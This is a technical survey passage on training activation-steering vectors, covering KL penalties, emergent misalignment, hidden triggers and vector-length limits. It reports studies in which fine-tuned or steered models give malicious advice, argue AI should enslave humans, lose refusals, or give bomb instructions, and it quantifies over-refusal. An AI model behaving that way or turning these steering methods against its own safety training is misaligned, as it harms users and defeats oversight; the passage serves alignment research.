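By contrast, the balance between the two cross-entropy terms hardly mattered in a test on Llama 3 8B. Weights from 0.2 to 0.8 on either term, with the two summing to 1, worked about equally well, but dropping either term made the direction much worse.

A KL measurement can also filter candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues rejected mean-difference directions if ablating them changed the output on harmless prompts too much. When Wollschläger and colleagues applied this test to Qwen2.5 7B, only one combination of layer and token position gave a direction that passed and also controlled refusal. With the KL penalty in the loss, a researcher can choose the layer and train a direction there to have small side effects, rather than relying on one of the mean-difference directions to have them.

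### Matching activations at a later layer

Other methods protect the model's activations instead of its output probabilities. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, begin with a mean-difference vector $v_A$ that works but has a side effect, and train a replacement $v$. Their loss compares activations of the last prompt token at a later layer $m$, written $z_m$:

$$L(v) = \|z_m^{v}(x_A) - z_m^{v_A}(x_A)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z_m^{v}(x_B) - z_m^{0}(x_B)\|^2.$$

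The new vector $v$ has to reproduce the old vector's effect on prompts $x_A$, where the steering should act, and match the unsteered model's behaviour on prompts $x_B$, where the old vector did harm. After each step, the training code rescales $v$ to the length of $v_A$, so training can't reduce the side effect just by shrinking the vector.

The loss weights every direction at layer $m$ equally, even though some have little effect on the output. But it is simple, and Aravindan and colleagues needed only 32 prompts of each kind and a few minutes of training. One of their vectors was meant to make Qwen2.5-7B more willing to accept correction, but it also raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with from 28.7% to 45.0%. OPIUM brought that share back to about the unsteered level and kept the intended effect.

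The drawback was clearer when they repaired a vector that makes the model refuse. The table shows how often each model fully complied with benign requests that look suspicious, and how often it complied with harmful ones.

| Model | Benign requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| with refusal vector | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| with OPIUM | 61.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unsteered | 43.7% | 25.3% |
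| with refusal vector | 39.0% | 15.3% |
| with OPIUM | 41.0% | 20.3% |

On Qwen, OPIUM removed the over-refusal completely but gave up about three quarters of the protection against harmful requests. On Llama, it gave up half of the protection and recovered less than half of the lost compliance. A different $\lambda$ might shift the balance. Aravindan and colleagues warn that the method can fail when the wanted and unwanted effects are entangled. For example, if a vector makes the model answer in another language, its refusals of harmful requests should change language too, but matching the unsteered model on those requests would push the refusals back towards English. They have no principled way to choose the layer $m$.

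*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) fixes how closely the steered activation should align with the target direction, then looks for the activation that meets this requirement with the least change along all other meaningful directions. The optimisation problem is exact and uses no later layer, but the result depends on which other directions count as meaningful.

### Making the steering vanish on ordinary prompts

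A fixed vector has to be harmless on every prompt it isn't meant for. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, drop the fixed vector to avoid this. They multiply the activation by a trained matrix $M$ and add the result:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha M h.$$

The matrix $M$ has to give zero for benign prompts and the refusal direction $r$ for malicious ones. Sheng and colleagues collect the last-token activations of many benign prompts and find their null space, the directions in which these activations have no component. They build $M$ so that it responds only to the part of an activation that lies in the null space. They then fit $M$ by linear regression, with a penalty on large entries, so that malicious activations produce $r$.

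As an example with two entries, suppose all benign activations lie along the first axis, such as $(2, 0)$ and $(5, 0)$, and a malicious one is $(3, 4)$. The null space is the second axis. If $r = (1, 1)$, then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.25\\ 0 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

turns $(3, 4)$ into $(1, 1)$ and both benign activations into $(0, 0)$. Increasing $\alpha$ strengthens the refusal without touching the benign prompts, whereas under a KL penalty a stronger vector always costs more.

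This works only to the extent that the two kinds of prompt have different activations. A new benign prompt with an activation of $(4, 1)$ would receive a quarter of the refusal vector. Real activations rarely have a component of exactly zero along any direction, so the steering on benign prompts is small but not zero. For activations with 4,096 entries, the matrix has almost 17 million entries and a vector has only 4,096, so the matrix can fit far more detail in its training prompts, including accidental patterns.

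### Training the model to tolerate the vector

In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) keep the vectors fixed and instead train the model with the KL penalty. Their method, KL-then-steer, minimises KL(steered ‖ original), where the steered model is the one being trained and the original is unsteered. They trained Llama-2-chat-7B with LoRA on a general set of questions. Each steered batch used a different mean-difference vector, built from sentences about concepts such as crime or anger, at a random positive or negative strength. Other batches had no steering, so that the model would also keep its normal behaviour when the vector was off.

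Steering the trained model towards harmlessness at several layers prevented 44% of the jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) that succeeded on the original model. Its score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions graded by GPT-4, fell by about 1.5%. When a vector against flattery was applied at the same strength to both models, the trained model chose the user's suggested answer less often than the original and was right more often.

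Stickland and colleagues found that this training doesn't teach the model to ignore steering altogether, though in principle it should. They explain that this is because the training questions were ordinary ones and jailbreaks look different, so steering stays effective on jailbreaks. If so, the method works because the KL penalty doesn't carry over fully to prompts unlike those in the retain set. The main drawback is that the method changes the model's weights, so deleting the vector no longer restores the original model exactly.

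### The retain set's blind spots

For a penalty that is supposed to protect everything, the same gap is a weakness. The matrix $F$ depends on the retain prompts, and a direction that has little effect on them is nearly free to use, whatever it does elsewhere. Adding a third entry to the earlier example shows how far this can go. Suppose the target loss hardly depends on it, with a slope of 0.1, and the retain prompts hardly respond to it either, with a sensitivity of 0.001:

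$$F = \text{diag}(1, 100, 0.001), \qquad g = (1, 2, 0.1).$$

Now $F^{-1}g = (1, 0.02, 100)$. Scaled to a gain of 5, the best vector is about $(0.45, 0.01, 45)$, with a KL of 1.1 on the retain prompts, about a tenth of the previous best of 12. But if some other task has a sensitivity of 1 to the third entry, the KL there is about 1,026, roughly five times that of the unpenalised vector. The formula wouldn't be accurate for such a long vector, but the penalty does favour directions that the retain prompts barely test. A limit on the vector's length would prevent this extreme case.

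The choice of prompts therefore matters more than the exact weight. A retain set of friendly chat may leave arithmetic unprotected, so it makes sense to include samples of every ability worth keeping. The set should also include prompts that resemble the target behaviour's triggers but don't call for the behaviour, a role TruthfulQA questions may have played for refusal. Whether such prompts can confine a vector to a narrow behaviour is a separate question. Text that the unsteered model predicts with near certainty adds little protection against small changes, because the variance in the formula is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability.

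There is some evidence that the protection extends to similar data. Yu and colleagues replaced one MLP in the model with a transcoder, a wider network in which only a few units are active at a time. While they trained the transcoder, a KL penalty kept the steered model's answers to harmful requests from SALAD-Bench, a safety dataset, close to the original ones. They then trained steering vectors on the altered model without a further penalty. With these vectors, the altered Gemma-3-4B complied with 14.4% of 1,073 requests from three other safety datasets, compared with 42.5% for the original model steered with the same kind of vector. For Gemma-3-12B, the rates were 12.9% and 35.0%. But all four datasets consist of harmful requests, so this doesn't test whether the penalty also protects arithmetic or general knowledge.

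Like the target loss, the penalty uses teacher forcing, so it misses errors that build up as the model writes. Suppose steering gives the model a 1% chance at each token of starting a digression about bridges. The KL divergence, with the unsteered model as its first argument, is then about 0.01 per token. But the chance of at least one digression over 100 tokens is 63%, and the penalty never scores what the model writes after a digression starts. Entesari and colleagues also distinguish their own measurements, which cover only the unsteered model's text, from errors that build up during generation.

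### A smaller edit is not always a cleaner one

A penalty can also reduce side effects simply by weakening the steering. *The Halt Vector* (Jayabahu and Adeleke, 2026) reports this effect with a penalty on activations rather than KL, used to train weights rather than a vector. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, often keeps reasoning long after it could have answered. Adding a direction at layer 18 made it stop sooner, and the goal was to train the weights to produce the same effect without steering.

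The first loss rewarded movement along this direction. Activations also drifted in other directions, and the model with the most movement wrote 43% more instead of less. The next loss also penalised this drift and was tested with three different weights. The table gives movement and drift as multiples of the shift that steering would have added.

| Penalty weight | Movement along the direction | Drift in other directions | Drift per unit of movement |
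|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1474 | 0.769 | 5.22 |
| 1 | 0.0120 | 0.053 | 4.43 |
| 4 | 0.0046 | 0.044 | 9.46 |
| 16 | 0.0008 | 0.041 | 50.91 |

The drift fell by about 95%, but the movement fell by more than 99%. The largest weight looks best by drift alone, but it left the model almost unchanged. Jayabahu and Adeleke had decided in advance to test a version's behaviour only if it reached a ratio of 3.66, and none did. They call the result "uninformative" about whether such a penalty could work, because no version kept enough of the wanted effect. After seeing the results, they chose not to try smaller weights. A loss that specified the whole steered activation, much as OPIUM's does, did work. It cut thinking by about 25% on the training problems, with accuracy of 79.2% instead of 81.2%.

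Making a steering vector ten times shorter cuts its gain about tenfold and its KL about a hundredfold, so even its KL per unit of gain falls about tenfold, although its direction is the same. A fair comparison of two vectors first adjusts their steering factors so that both have the same effect on the target, then compares their KL.

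## Can a penalty make a vector learn only a narrow behaviour?

A KL penalty can roughly preserve a model's general abilities, but confining a vector to one narrow behaviour is harder. A researcher might want a vector that changes how a model answers medical questions but not how it answers questions about money, even though the two kinds of question look alike and the vector is applied to both.

The standard test case is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data makes a model misbehave broadly. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models then acted deceptively, gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans, all on tasks unrelated to coding. The effect disappeared when the training data included an innocent reason for the flaws, such as a security course. Betley, Warncke and colleagues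 (2026) found that these models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, so the effect is not just a loss of refusals. Training on bad medical advice produces the same effect more strongly than training on insecure code.

### Forcing the narrow solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally (*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*). After ordinary training on 6,000 examples, their 48-layer chat model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

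The first method tried was diluting the bad medical advice with good advice from other domains. Misalignment still spread when only one example in six was bad. It disappeared at a dilution of 1 to 12, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

A KL penalty worked better. GPT-4o rewrote each medical example, with its good and bad answers, for another domain such as finance, keeping the structure as similar as possible. The loss combined cross-entropy on the bad medical advice with the KL divergence from the original model on these parallel texts. Because the parallel texts included bad answers as well as good ones, the penalty directly opposed any rise in the probability of bad financial advice.

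With this loss, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The method worked at layer 24 for both a single steering vector and two LoRA adapters. For the vector, the best penalty weight was $10^6$. Wollschläger and colleagues used a weight of 1 for refusal, though weights from different set-ups aren't directly comparable.

With weaker penalties, some models gave no misaligned answers at first, but did once Soligo and colleagues scaled up the trained parameters. These models had learned the general direction, but too weakly for it to show. With strong penalties, scaling up didn't produce misaligned answers. Testing a vector only at its intended strength is therefore not enough to show that it is narrow, and a researcher should also raise the steering factor and look for misbehaviour outside the target behaviour.

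### Why training prefers the broad solution

Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways, and the general one came out ahead each time.

- **Efficiency.** They rescaled each trained solution to a range of lengths and measured the loss on the medical data at each one. The narrow solution usually needed a greater length to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.
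- **Stability.** They replaced part of each solution $x$ with noise $y$ at right angles to it, using $x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, for example, $x = (5, 0)$ and $y = (0, 5)$ give $(4, 3)$, which has the same length but a different direction. The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every noise level.
- **Influence on pre-training text.** The general direction had more influence on text of the kind the model learned from before its chat training.

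The difference in length is what the earlier formula for the best vector under a KL penalty predicts.

The higher loss is less surprising than it may seem, because an extra term in the loss generally makes the fit to the training data worse, as one reader pointed out when the team first presented the results online. A more informative result is that when the team removed the penalty from a narrow solution and kept training, both the vector and the adapters drifted back to general misalignment. Adding the penalty to a general solution eventually made it narrow. The narrow solution therefore seems to be unstable without the penalty, not just hard for training to find.

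Changing the learning-rate schedule doesn't produce a narrow solution either. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules, including some that periodically raise the rate again. No run was clearly better aligned than another while fitting the training data at least as well. They trained weights with LoRA, so this is only indirect evidence about steering vectors.

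Why should a model that misbehaves everywhere fit medical data better than one that misbehaves only on medical questions? In the same online discussion, a member of Soligo's team suggested that cross-entropy heavily punishes a condition that sometimes fails. Suppose the general solution gives the next word of the bad advice a probability of 0.5 on every question, for a loss of 0.69. A conditional solution gives it 0.6 on 95% of questions, but on the other 5% it fails to recognise the question as medical and gives the word a probability of one in a million. The conditional solution has the higher average probability, 0.57, but its average loss is

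$$0.95 \times 0.51 + 0.05 \times 13.8 \approx 1.18.$$

Language models are very good at recognising medical questions, but even slight uncertainty can raise a narrow model's loss. A question about jaw pain could be medical or dental, and a model that is only 95% sure it is medical has to temper its bad advice. If that lowers the probability of a word from 0.6 to 0.57, the loss on that word rises by 0.05, an increase the general solution avoids. If this explanation is right, a narrow model should be less confident in its bad advice on questions that sound less medical. The discussion proposed that as a test but didn't report a result.

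The argument explains why a condition is a disadvantage, but not why one direction in the model covers bad medical advice, malice and talk of world domination. Soligo and colleagues treat that as an open question.

### How a fixed vector can act conditionally

A steering vector does not itself depend on the input, so if it affects medical and financial questions differently, the difference has to come from the layers after it.

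Those layers can supply one, because their outputs don't always change in proportion to the shift. Consider a simplified MLP unit that outputs nothing until its input exceeds 3. Suppose medical questions give it an input of 2.5 and financial questions 0.5, and the vector adds 1 to both. The medical input becomes 3.5, which switches the unit on, while the financial input becomes 1.5, which does not. At three times the steering factor, the inputs become 5.5 and 3.5, and the unit switches on for both. A vector that depends on thresholds like this one is narrow only up to a certain strength.

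Attention can also make a vector's effect depend on the prompt. It compares a query computed from the current token with keys computed from earlier tokens, and copies information from the tokens that match. Adding a vector changes the query, but this has little effect unless the prompt contains a token with a matching key.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a steering vector to make Gemma 3 12B choose risky options when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe options otherwise. The vector acted on the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, yet the model made the right choice on nearly all new examples of the same kind. When they replaced the last token's queries at every layer with those of the unsteered model, the trigger stopped working. They describe this evidence as preliminary. The task was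 meant to test whether the model could report that it had a hidden trigger. The steered model failed to do so, as did a model fine-tuned with LoRA.

The training data in that experiment included prompts with and without the trigger, so a vector that caused risky choices everywhere would have had a high loss. A dataset of only bad medical advice contains no such counterexamples, so "always give bad advice" and "give bad medical advice" fit it equally well, although the second is slightly more complex because it has a condition. The KL penalty adds the missing counterexamples.

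Fine-tuning can make a LoRA adapter act like a fixed vector, even though adapters can act selectively. On several other tasks, Wang and colleagues found that an adapter at one layer added nearly the same direction to every token they checked, both in training prompts and in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

### Spreading from a single example

Fine-tuning seems to need varied data to cause broad misalignment, but Dunefsky's steering vectors caused it after training on one malicious code snippet each. He asked the steered model eight open-ended questions and collected 150 to 200 answers to each. When asked for its thoughts on humans and AI, the model sometimes wrote "Resistance is futile", and when asked about dinner guests, it sometimes named Hitler. Such answers almost never appeared without steering. The vectors often made the model refuse, so he also added a second vector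 trained to prevent refusals. That vector alone caused much less misalignment, so it doesn't explain the result. Vectors trained on less obviously malicious snippets didn't seem to cause broad misalignment, though he reports this only as an impression.

Dunefsky attributes the vector's generalization to its small capacity as well as his target loss. He sees the small capacity as strong regularization that makes solutions specific to the training example harder to learn than general ones.

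Consistent with this, Soligo and colleagues got narrow misalignment without any penalty when they trained repeatedly on very few examples. This worked with up to about 4 examples for a rank-1 adapter and up to 15 to 25 for a rank-32 adapter, so greater capacity allowed more examples to be learned separately. However, these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases all their misaligned answers were in Mandarin. A rank-1 adapter can also vary the strength of its direction with the activation, which a fixed vector can't.

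But small capacity can't be the whole explanation, because a single vector did learn the narrow behaviour when trained with the KL penalty. Low capacity may favour the general solution without ruling out the narrow one. Dunefsky didn't train his vectors with a penalty on unrelated questions, which would be the natural way to test this.

### Where to put the retain prompts

Fine-tuning doesn't spread misalignment evenly across prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and measured how far each was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.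 The correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts, because they averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported results from the best layer.

If the same holds for vectors, the most important retain prompts are those that resemble the training data but aren't part of it, like the parallel examples that Soligo and colleagues used. A retain set of general chat might not protect the questions that the vector is most likely to affect by mistake.

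Li and colleagues also dispute the idea, supported by the work on narrow vectors, that there is one general misalignment direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from models trained on medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the medical and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Ablating the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice increased its misalignment. A penalty that keeps a vector away from one known "evil" direction could therefore miss another, while a KL penalty on outputs doesn't require knowing the direction in advance.

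Format also affects misalignment. Rewriting the same content from advice into code, or the reverse, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to undo misalignment almost at once, largely because their answers differed in length from the bad ones. When the lengths matched, the model could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. If the retain texts differ from the target texts in length or layout, a vector could use that difference as its condition, and the behaviour might then appear on a short question about money. Matching the structure of the two sets, as GPT-4o did for the medical data, reduces this risk.

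Untrained vectors can also spread misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, subtracted the original Qwen3.5-27B's activations from those of a copy fine-tuned on insecure code, and added the difference to the original model. Harmful answers became more common in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks. The effect grew with steering strength, then declined as the text became incoherent. But those benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so they measure the loss of refusals more than diffuse misbehaviour, which Betley and colleagues treat as distinct.

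### Other penalties, and ordinary data

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several ways to keep fine-tuning narrow. They trained weights with LoRA on harmful data about code, law, medicine and security. The table averages their Qwen2.5-7B results over the four datasets, with each defence at its chosen setting.

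| Training | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned in the training domain | Incoherent on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| 5% ordinary data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| 5% selected data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

A good narrow solution has a low number in the first column and a high one in the second. The KL penalty removed most of the spread but also about half of the narrow behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL on the harmful training data itself, so the penalty worked directly against the training target. On the medical data, a weight of 0.03 kept bad advice at 52.5% and only halved the general misalignment, from 19.8% to 10.3%. A weight of 0.3 eliminated the general misalignment but left only 6.6% bad advice. The penalty on other domains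 avoided this trade-off, which suggests the choice of prompts matters more than the use of KL itself, though the two studies differ in model and data.

The same conflict can block harmless learning. In an arithmetic task where the symbols for operations changed meaning, such as plus for times, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached only 0% or 1%. The penalty didn't hurt performance on questions in Faroese, so it doesn't block all new learning.

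The feature-distance penalty adds the squared distance between the two models' activations at every fifth layer to the loss. It had almost no effect at any weight from 0.01 to 1, but a larger weight might have worked. It was also computed on the training data, whereas OPIUM's activation penalty limits changes on separate prompts.

Mixing 5% harmless questions and answers into the training data worked best, cutting general misalignment without reducing the narrow behaviour. This worked better still when Kaczér and colleagues chose answers that were much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned model. A broadly misaligned solution has a high loss on those examples. They left out refusals, because these made the model's answers to general questions less coherent.

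Ordinary data reduced misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, but in Soligo and colleagues' experiments misalignment spread even when five sixths of the data was good advice. Model size may explain part of the difference. On the 32-billion-weight Qwen, 5% ordinary data left general misalignment at 11.3% after medical training, compared with 35.4% without it. Capacity may also matter, since Kaczér and colleagues used rank-32 adapters on both attention and MLP weights, which have far more room to learn when to misbehave than a change at a single layer. If capacity does matter, a steering vector would benefit less from ordinary data than their models did.

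## What does limiting the length of the vector achieve?

Limiting the vector's length doesn't require texts on which the vector should have little effect, as KL penalties and harmless training data do. It also stops the vector from growing endlessly on short targets, where a loss that raises likelihood keeps falling as the vector gets longer. The relevant length is $\|\alpha v\|$, because the steering factor $\alpha$ scales the vector $v$.

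### Four ways to control the length

Let $v' = v - \eta g$ be the vector after an ordinary training step, where $g$ is the gradient, or Adam's rescaled version of it. The strictest method rescales the vector to a chosen length $R$ after every step:

$$v \leftarrow R\,\frac{v'}{\|v'\|}.$$

If $v$ is rescaled to length $R$ after each step, training determines only its direction. With $R = 5$, a step that ends at $(6, 8)$ is rescaled to $(3, 4)$, and so is one that ends at $(0.6, 0.8)$. Wollschläger and colleagues used this rescaling for their refusal direction, and Aravindan and colleagues used it when repairing vectors. Some implementations also remove the gradient's component along $v$ before the step, because that component would only change the length and the rescaling would undo it.

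A looser method, projection into a ball, rescales only when the vector exceeds a cap $c$:

$$v \leftarrow v' \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\|v'\|}\right).$$

A cap of 5 leaves a vector of length 3 unchanged. If a longer vector always lowers the loss, the vector ends up at the cap, and the result is much the same as with a fixed length. The two methods differ when another loss term, such as a KL penalty, keeps the vector shorter than the cap.

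An L2 penalty adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|v\|^2$ to the loss. Under plain gradient descent, each step then shrinks the vector slightly before moving it:

$$v \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,v - \eta\,\nabla_v L.$$

The vector stops growing when the pull towards zero, $\lambda\|v\|$, equals the slope of the loss. In the earlier example of a one-token target, a vector of length 1 gives a margin of 2, and the margin grows in proportion to length.

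| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Final length | Probability of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 1.32 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.24 | 0.99 |

The penalty gives the vector a finite optimal length. Changing the penalty weight $\lambda$ by a factor of a hundred changes that length by only a factor of about four.

With Adam, researchers usually shrink the vector in a step separate from the gradient update, called weight decay. This is a much weaker limit. If an entry's gradient keeps the same sign, Adam moves the entry by about $\eta$ per step, while the decay removes $\eta\lambda$ times its current value. The two balance only when the entry reaches $1/\lambda$, or 100 for the common setting of $\lambda = 0.01$. In 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.04, an entry can move only about 4. Wu et al. and Bao et al. set weight decay to zero, so their AxBench results don't show whether strong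 weight decay would help.

The fourth method splits the vector into a direction and a factor and trains both. If $g$ now stands for the gradient with respect to the added vector $\alpha v$, the two gradients are

$$\nabla_v L = \alpha g, \qquad \frac{dL}{d\alpha} = g \cdot v,$$

and each parameter has its own learning rate. This puts no limit on the length. It makes the strength something that training can adjust quickly or slowly, independently of the direction.

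### What a long vector does to the activation

Before a layer uses an activation, a normalisation step divides it by a measure of its own length. Adding a vector makes the activation longer, so this division shrinks whatever was there before. If the added vector is at right angles to the activation $h$, the original content keeps a fraction

$$\frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2 + \|\alpha v\|^2}}$$

of its normalised size. For an activation of length 100:

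| Length of the added vector | Original content kept | Similarity of two unrelated activations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.5% | 0.01 |
| 50 | 89% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 71% | 0.50 |
| 200 | 45% | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.99 |

The last column shows the cosine similarity after steering between the activations of two tokens that were at right angles before it. With a steering vector of length 200, the activations are already very similar, and at 1,000 the later layers receive nearly the same input for both tokens. This is why a model under very strong steering writes nearly the same text whatever the prompt.

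The added vector also reduces the relative effect of later layers. Each layer reads a normalised input, so its output stays roughly the usual size, but the residual stream it is added to is now longer. An output of length 20 would be 20% as long as an activation of length 100, but only 9% as long as that activation after a steering vector of length 200 is added.

Activations usually get longer with depth, so the same steering vector usually changes them proportionally less at later layers. For example, adding an orthogonal vector of length 50 to an activation of length 100 gives a result with a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the original, compared with 0.99 for an activation of length 400. A length cap chosen at layer 10 therefore doesn't carry over to layer 20 or to another model.

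### Why equal lengths can do unequal damage

The table assumes a right angle, and the result changes a lot without it. For example, two changes of length 80 can have opposite effects on the activation $(80, 60)$, in which the second entry makes up 60% of the length. Adding $(80, 0)$ gives $(160, 60)$ and reduces that share to 35%. Subtracting the same vector gives $(0, 60)$, which leaves only the second entry for the next layer.

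The damage a steering vector does on unrelated prompts depends more on how sensitive those prompts are to its direction than on its length. Under the earlier KL approximation, a short vector along a sensitive direction can do more damage than a much longer one along another direction. A cap low enough to prevent damage along the first would therefore block useful steering along the second.

At a given length, a vector's effect depends heavily on its direction. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, compared trained vectors with random ones of the same length. The random vectors typically left the model's usual answer unchanged or only rephrased it. They attribute this to the huge number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, which makes a random direction unlikely to line up with any that the model uses.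 In a model with 5,120 entries per activation, a random vector of length 100 typically moves the activation by only about 1.4 along any particular direction.

Researchers can't find a safe length by testing random vectors, because training searches for directions that affect the model strongly. A length that is harmless in a random direction may be far too large in a trained one.

### When the radius is the main setting

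Mack and Turner wanted to discover behaviours that a model can produce but normally doesn't, without naming them in advance. They had no target text, so they trained a vector at an early layer to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form the problem is

$$\max_v \sum_t \|z_t(v) - z_t(0)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\| = R,$$

where $z_t(v)$ is the later activation of token $t$ with the vector added and $z_t(0)$ is the same activation without it. Nothing in this objective rewards sensible text. The only protection against nonsense is the radius $R$.

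Mack feared that no length would work, because a short vector would do nothing and a long one would produce gibberish. But for most of the examples he tried, an intermediate length gave varied and fluent answers. He trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat with the single prompt "How can I make a bomb?", making each one perpendicular to those before it. Most only reworded the model's refusal. Two made the model give real instructions, and two others made it answer as if the question were about a game, either Dungeons & Dragons or Minecraft.

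Even a well-chosen radius didn't prevent damage. The Minecraft vector made the model explain diamond mining in terms of the game, as a vector for general Minecraft behaviour should, but it also made the model claim that a player can tame a wolf with raw fish. The unsteered model correctly named bones when the question mentioned Minecraft, so steering had disturbed knowledge the model had.

The post recommends a small radius and many training runs from different starting points for finding important directions. A larger radius gives more varied but less meaningful behaviours. Mack tuned the radius by hand. In the comments, he proposed automating this by measuring how much the steered answers differ from one another at each radius and picking the radius where the variety suddenly jumps. Readers who tried this on Llama-3.2-1B found that variety rose and then fell, because past the jump the model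 wrote repetitive text and their measure counted repetitive answers as similar. Choosing the radius with the most variety worked reasonably well.

The radius also affects which direction training finds. Mack skipped training and calculated the directions in which an extremely short vector has the greatest effect. On Qwen-1.8B, these directions did nothing interesting at any length. So the best direction for a tiny vector can be useless when scaled up, and the reverse may also hold. Training a vector with a cap of 50 can therefore give a different direction from training one to a length of 200 and dividing it by four.

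### Fixed, sampled and trained factors

Bao and colleagues compared three ways of handling the steering factor on AxBench. The table gives overall steering scores for vectors that were trained with cross-entropy and act on every token.

| Steering factor | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 in training | 0.072 | 0.024 | – |
| Sampled in training, then selected | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
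| Trained with the direction | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |

Training with a fixed factor of 1 failed even though the AxBench evaluation allowed a different factor afterwards. The best factor was usually still about 1, so rescaling could not fix these vectors.

Sampling draws a new factor at every training step, from 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 for the Gemma models. The vector has to lower the loss at all of these strengths. A direction that works at only one strength does badly on average, and so does a vector so long that the text becomes incoherent at a factor of 20. The disadvantage is that one vector must work across a tenfold range of strengths, and the researcher still has to find the best factor for each vector. On AxBench, trying all 14 factors means generating 140 answers per concept.

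Training the factor removes the per-vector search but requires more tuning beforehand. Bao and colleagues estimate that this tuning takes up to 768 extra runs, which the skipped searches make up for after about 55 vectors. They count testing one factor as one training run. For anyone who needs only one vector, selecting the factor afterwards takes less compute.

### Why the two learning rates should be reciprocal

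Training both parameters from arbitrary starting values doesn't work well, so Bao and colleagues worked out how the settings should change with the model's width $n$, the number of entries in an activation. They borrowed the method from work on LoRA. Let $z = \alpha v$ be what the vector adds. One training step changes it by

$$\Delta z = \Delta\alpha\, v + \alpha\, \Delta v + \Delta\alpha\, \Delta v.$$

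The first term comes from changing only the factor, the second from changing only the direction, and the third from changing both.

They ask for two things as the width grows. The entries of $z$ should stay about as large as those of an ordinary activation, which don't grow or shrink with width. And each of the three terms should also keep that size, so that neither parameter does all the learning. The rest follows in three steps:

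1. Adam rescales gradients to a size of about 1, so a step changes the factor by about $\eta_\alpha$ and each entry of the direction by about $\eta_v$.
2. The third term therefore has entries of about $\eta_\alpha\eta_v$. For these to stay constant, the learning rates must be reciprocal in scale, meaning that if one doubles with width, the other halves.
3. The first term has entries of about $\eta_\alpha$ times the entries of $v$. This stays constant only if the entries of $v$ are about as large as $\eta_v$, so they mustn't start out on a larger scale. By the same argument, the starting factor mustn't be on a larger scale than $\eta_\alpha$.

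With a standard random start, the direction's entries are about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. Bao and colleagues therefore scale the direction's learning rate $\eta_v$ as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the factor's learning rate $\eta_\alpha$ as $\sqrt{n}$, and start the factor at $\beta\sqrt{n}$, where $\beta$ is a constant. If $\eta_v = 0.04$ and $\eta_\alpha = 25$ suit a model of width 1,024, the rule suggests 0.02 and 50 at width 4,096. The values for the first model still have to come from a search.

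The same rule holds for clamping, which sets an activation's component along the direction to a fixed value instead of adding to it. In theory clamping is more stable, but it made no essential difference in their experiments.

### How much the starting values matter

Bao and colleagues tested the theory on ten concepts per model with three random seeds, varying the starting factor, the starting direction and the factor's learning rate. Results depended strongly on all three. Scores were high only when the starting factor and its learning rate were both moderately large, with $\beta$ above 1 and $\eta_\alpha$ above $\eta_v$. A longer starting direction helped vectors that steer only a few prompt tokens but not those that act on every token, which also worked over a narrower range of learning rates.

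This test used only the concept grade. Strong steering can raise that grade while ruining the answer, so the test may favour larger factors than a user would want.

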